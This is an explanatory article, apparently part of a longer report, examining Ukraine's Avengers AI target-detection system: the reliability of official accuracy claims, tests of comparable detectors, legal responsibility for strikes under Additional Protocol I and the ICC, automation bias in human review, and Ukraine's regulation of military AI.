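No outside organisation appears to have published a test of Avengers' detection performance. NATO's communications agency (NCIA) repeated the figure of 12,000 a week in *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024). The same article quotes a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, Yelyzaveta Boiko, as saying that Avengers detects "12,000 targets daily". The daily figure, which is seven times as high, was probably a slip, but the agency printed both without comment.

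Newspapers mostly attributed the figure to the ministry, as Ukrainska Pravda did in *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024), but their wording varied. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024) gave "up to 12,000", and ITC.ua's *Avengers AI helps the Ukrainian military identify enemy vehicles* gave "more than 12 thousand". Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) repeated Shmyhal's 70% and 2.2 seconds, and Rozouvan repeated the August 2026 figures, both with attribution. Even Andreasen, who had seen parts of the system in use, relied on the ministry for Shmyhal's two figures. These reports are good evidence of what the ministry said, but they don't independently confirm its figures.

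Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported that the ministry declined to give Reuters information about Avengers. The article's figure of two million hours of drone footage is for OCHI, a separate non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, so it does not show how much video Avengers has analysed.

### Tests of comparable detectors

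Researchers have tested other detectors more openly. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) examined how well publicly available models find military vehicles without any military training data. They used pictures from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. Only the project's partners can access these pictures, so none of the models could have seen them in training.

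The test set had 3,316 frames from 80 videos, in which human annotators had marked 5,269 vehicles and 5,414 people. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and 2S3 self-propelled howitzers, all Soviet designs, as well as civilian cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hid some of them. The researchers tested eight families of models, six from the widely used YOLO series and two of a newer type, DETR. They tested each model as its developers had released it, and again after further training on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs.

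The measure was average precision. To calculate it, researchers lower the cut-off score step by step, record the precision at each level of recall, and average the results. A perfect detector scores 100%. In the more lenient version, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between its rectangle and the human-drawn one is at least half of the total area the two cover.

The best model scored 29.3% overall on this measure. For pictures taken from the air, the best score was 27.1%, from a DETR model with additional training on VisDrone's civilian drone footage. The same model scored 17.5% without that training. The additional training improved every family of models on pictures from the air but made them worse on pictures from the ground.

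Object size affected the scores even more. On a stricter version of the measure, which also requires closer-fitting rectangles, the best score was 58.9% for large objects and 8.1% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. No model reached 10% on small objects seen from the air. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that military detectors still need training on military pictures.

The study's 27% is not directly comparable with the ministry's 70%, so the difference does not show that the ministry is exaggerating. Average precision also penalises false alarms and badly placed rectangles, so a detector can have high recall and a low score. Some models in the study scored lower because their rectangle left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to someone looking for tanks. The models were not trained on military data, while the Avengers team trained its own on battlefield footage. The test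 was also narrow, with all the aerial pictures coming from 13 videos at one French site and all the ground pictures from Norway. Differences in scenery could therefore explain part of the gap between the aerial and ground scores.

Avengers probably also detects targets less reliably when they appear small in the image, though the gap may differ, and a single average can hide it. Suppose half the targets appear large and the software finds 95% of them, while the other half appear small and it finds 45%. Its overall recall would be 70%, but a unit watching a distant tree line from high altitude would miss more than half of the vehicles there if it relied on the software alone.

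## Who is responsible when a detection leads to a strike?

Myronenko told United24 Media that AI detects a target and recommends an attack, but the operator makes the final decision. According to the outlet, the Defence Ministry and its minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, rely on a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an attack before it happens.

In the published accounts of Avengers at work, the software marks an object and a person decides what it is. None of them describes the software recommending an attack. "Human in the loop" can also mean less human control than the phrase suggests. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces left decisions to attack to people, but it also described the human's role as being able to override an autonomous system. If the radio link fails, an attack that needs a soldier's approval doesn't happen, but one that the soldier can only override goes ahead.

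### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a farmer's lorry in a village behind the Russian front line. Avengers marks it, an analyst logs it as a military truck, and 40 minutes later another drone destroys it.

The mistake could have started with a labeller who marked civilian lorries as military in the training frames. A developer could have set the cut-off score too low, or tested the model on too little civilian traffic. The analyst, with up to thirty feeds to watch, could have accepted the detection without zooming in. The commander might have ordered the strike without asking how old the sighting was or who else was in the street. The drone operator, the last person to see the lorry, might have ignored the vegetable crates on the back, or had too poor a picture to notice them.

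Each of these people relies on the work of those before them. A symbol on the DELTA map does not show how long the analyst looked at the video, although a commander can check any image attached to the record. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, warned in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that when several decision-support systems feed into one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process. The "operator" Myronenko refers to could be the analyst or the drone pilot, who see different pictures at different times.

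### What the law requires

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds Ukraine. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

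In the lorry example, these duties fall most clearly on the commander. Depending on the circumstances, it may be feasible to open the attached image, message the crew that reported the lorry, or send a drone back for another look. The same article requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so the drone operator cannot rely on the commander's order alone after seeing the crates. The labeller and the developer do not normally plan or decide on particular attacks.

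Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight, including those who clearly express an intention to surrender and those whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. It applies when an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that a person is out of the fight. A rectangle labelled "infantry" would not justify a strike if the video showed a man with his hands up.

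Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that the requirement covers decision-support software that affects how forces use their weapons, which would include Avengers. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Ukraine has done one. A single review would become outdated, because retraining a model can change the mistakes it makes.

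Under Article 86 of the Protocol, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and they failed to take all feasible measures to stop it. A commander who learned that analysts were approving detections without looking at them, and let them continue, would have a much weaker defence than one who had no reason to suspect it.

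Criminal guilt is harder to establish because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and people who honestly mistook the farmer's lorry for a military truck did not intend to attack a civilian object. A strike may therefore be wrongful without any individual being guilty of a crime. Ukraine would still be responsible as a state, whether the error began with the software or with a person, because Article 91 makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

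### Could the International Criminal Court prosecute?

For now, Ukraine has tried to rule this out for war crimes by its own nationals. In October 2024 it ratified the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2024), the official notice of the ratification, includes Ukraine's declaration under Article 124 that for seven years it will not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes its nationals have probably committed. The statute took effect for Ukraine on 1 January 2025, so the exclusion runs to the end of 2031. It does not cover genocide or crimes against humanity.

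According to Human Rights Watch (2024), only France and Colombia had used Article 124 before, and both restrictions have since ended. The organisation said that Ukraine's plan to use the article raised concerns about the country's commitment to justice for all victims. Koval and Soldatenko (2024), in *Why Is Ukraine Ratifying the Rome Statute With an Article 124 Caveat?*, were more sympathetic to the armed forces' fears. Courts and commanders can disagree about whether a strike was proportionate, and fear of prosecution could make Ukrainian forces hesitate when Russian forces do not.

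The declaration may not work as Ukraine intends. In 2015 Ukraine separately accepted the ICC's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory from February 2014 onwards, and lawyers disagree about whether the new declaration overrides that acceptance. Some also doubt that a state can exclude only its own nationals. On one reading, the court would lose jurisdiction over Russian war crimes in Ukraine as well. The court's judges would have to settle these questions if a prosecutor raised them.

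The declaration does not change what Ukrainian forces may lawfully attack, and Ukrainian courts can still try the cases. But Koval and Soldatenko point out that those courts are already swamped with war crimes cases. They add that Ukraine's military, unlike the US Army, has no robust system of in-house lawyers who can advise on targets continuously. A commander who doubts a detection may therefore have no lawyer to ask.

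### Why is a tank an easier case than a car or a soldier?

A tank is a military objective by its nature. If Avengers correctly identifies a Russian tank, the main remaining legal question is whether attacking it would harm too many civilians nearby. If the software mistakes a Ukrainian T-72 for a Russian one, a strike may kill or injure the Ukrainian crew, but it would not be an attack on civilians.

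A car becomes a military objective only through how people use it, and that use can change in minutes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A detector could correctly identify the vehicle as a bus on both journeys, so even perfect accuracy would not show whether an attack was lawful. The analyst would need other evidence, such as soldiers getting in or a weapon on the roof.

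It is even harder to judge whether a person is a lawful target. The law generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers, but a soldier may have been wounded or begun to surrender since the drone last had a clear view. Under the Protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law.

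According to the list Myronenko gave Macaulay, the Avengers training data includes cars and infantry. The list does not mention ambulances, protective emblems such as the red cross, or people labelled as civilians. If Avengers is not trained to recognise these, it may put a rectangle around a lorry but not around the family beside it, and an analyst who looks only at the rectangle could miss the family.

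### What if a drone searches and attacks by itself?

The official position is hard to reconcile with a drone that searches an assigned area by itself, one of the uses the ministry named in August 2026. Myronenko's account still holds if the drone needs approval before it attacks, but otherwise the operator has approved a search without seeing the target.

The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that attacked without human approval would meet that definition. CSIS found in its earlier study that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of its own, and that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for any unmanned system.

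Responsibility would then fall mainly on whoever launched the drone, or ordered the launch, because nobody makes a later decision. That person would have to judge in advance what the drone might find. The ICRC therefore wants binding limits on the area, duration and number of attacks. It also wants such weapons kept away from civilians and used only against objects that are military by nature. These conditions could allow a drone to spend ten minutes searching an empty field for howitzers, but would rule out a search for cars near a town.

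Pilots were still flying most drones in June 2026, according to Kiprinform's *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage* (2026), which relayed a Reuters interview with Tsvyok. For most strikes, then, the more pressing issue is how well people check the software's detections.

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Supporters argue that people make many mistakes without software, especially when tired, and CSIS gives this as a main reason for using AI. CSIS also says that recognition software can identify some decoys and camouflaged equipment that fool the human eye. The ICRC accepts that careful use of such tools could reduce civilian harm, for example by giving commanders fuller information or alerting them to civilians.

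Critics worry that the human check will become a formality. The ICRC warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and says that stress makes it worse. Someone who attacks solely because of that output becomes a "human rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) adds that opaque systems can weaken the judgment the law depends on. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that human oversight of military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran exists in name only. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules.

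Unexplained output is less of a problem for Avengers than for some other targeting systems. If software flags someone as a fighter because of a pattern in phone records, an officer may have no practical way to check the result. An Avengers analyst can check the picture for a howitzer. This helps much less when the object is only a few dozen pixels wide, and those are the cases in which the software is meant to be most useful. Tsvyok told United24 Media that explainable AI, which can justify the action it proposes, was essential.

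*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how readily people defer to advice when identifying aircraft. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed it in 14% of cases and the public in 23%. Both groups were most likely to do so when the advice supposedly came from an extensively tested AI.

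Those figures include cases in which the advice matched the first answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of how accurate the participants were. If people almost never changed an answer that matched the advice, the cadets changed about 28% of the answers it contradicted, and the public about 46%.

Following the advice was sometimes sensible, because it was often right. The public also had less reason than the cadets to trust their own answers, because they had scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, while the cadets had scored 77%. The results are encouraging about military training but do not prove that it caused the difference. Cadets in a survey are also under much less pressure than analysts in a command post.

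*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people watched a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

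The researchers did not intend that experiment to model real targeting. It tested memory, whereas an analyst can replay a video. But the participants who gave way had been less confident to begin with, which suggests that analysts would defer most when footage is blurry and distant.

Experience does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

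*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* also tested the argument about fatigue directly, in a search for undersea threats. It found that automatic cues did not improve detection while participants were alert. With the cues, participants performed no worse when tired, which supports the case for software. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, and a confident analyst is less likely to ask for a second look.

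Better software may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct detections in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. The ministry could measure the effect by inserting known false detections into the feeds and counting how many the analysts accept. It does not seem to have published such a test, and it has not published the software's precision.

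Tsvyok told Reuters that drones had already sped up the "kill chain", the process of planning and carrying out an attack, and that AI would speed it up further. A faster strike is less likely to hit a place the target has already left, but it gives everyone involved less time to notice a mistake.

### When the software also confirms the damage

Avengers may also have a role after a strike. Macaulay reported in March 2026 that it scans video to confirm damage to targets. The results feed a "cost-per-kill" measure, which guides how much funding drone manufacturers and units receive. Macaulay does not say whether people check the results before they are used.

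Using video for this makes sense because crews have an interest in exaggerating their success, and software can apply the same standard to all of them. The footage could also help investigators after a suspected wrongful strike.

Software that checks its own detections after a strike may repeat its mistakes. Suppose it takes a civilian lorry for a military one in 5% of cases, and a completely independent check does the same. Both would be wrong together in only 0.25% of cases. If the same model does both jobs, the figure could be close to 5%, because whatever caused the error before the strike may cause it again afterwards. The records would then list the civilian lorry as a destroyed military truck. If developers later used those records as training labels, the next model would learn the mistake.

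Funding could also change what units attack. A unit that spends $100,000 on drones and destroys 20 vehicles has a cost per kill of $5,000. If the software also counts five hits on vehicles that were already wrecks, the cost appears to fall to $4,000. This can happen without anyone cheating, but crews would soon learn what the software counts. If units are measured only on cost and kills, a strike that injures bystanders also counts the same as one that does not. The ministry may correct for these problems, but Macaulay's account does not mention it.

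Review by people outside the unit, or at least by a separately trained model, would make the score more trustworthy. This would matter most for cars, because correctly identifying a car does not show that it was a lawful target.

### Ukraine's own rules

Ukraine has deliberately regulated military AI lightly. According to a late-2024 CSIS study, the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is responsible for AI policy, said in a white paper that it did not intend to propose any regulation of defence AI. CSIS lists this permissive approach among the reasons Ukrainian developers could respond so quickly to needs at the front.

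The Defence Ministry's only initiative on regulating AI at that time was its involvement in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an international statement of principles. Under one provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. That would apply to Avengers analysts, but the declaration is not legally binding.

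Resolution No. 310 is binding. According to Asters' summary, it governs companies' access to the training platform and the export of what they build, but not how soldiers should check a detection before a strike. A company's liability under its agreement with the ministry is also separate from responsibility for an attack.

International rules could eventually fill some of the gap. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, based on a draft from UN talks. The draft requires human judgement and control, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer includes a provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wants both added. Such a treaty would apply much more clearly to a drone that searches and attacks by itself than to a detector whose results a person reviews.

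### Has Avengers led to a wrongful strike?

None of the official statements, press reports or studies of Avengers cited above describes a wrongful strike that began with one of its detections. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the video and the DELTA records are secret and many of the strikes land in Russian-controlled territory, where independent investigators can rarely work. Investigators who established that a drone had hit a civilian car would still need the records to learn whether software, an analyst or an informant had first reported the car.

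Maven's role in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed. Kahn and colleagues note that US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in that war to speed up targeting, but this does not establish whether it played any part in choosing the school. Similarly, knowing that a Ukrainian unit used Avengers would not be enough to link one of the system's detections to a particular strike.
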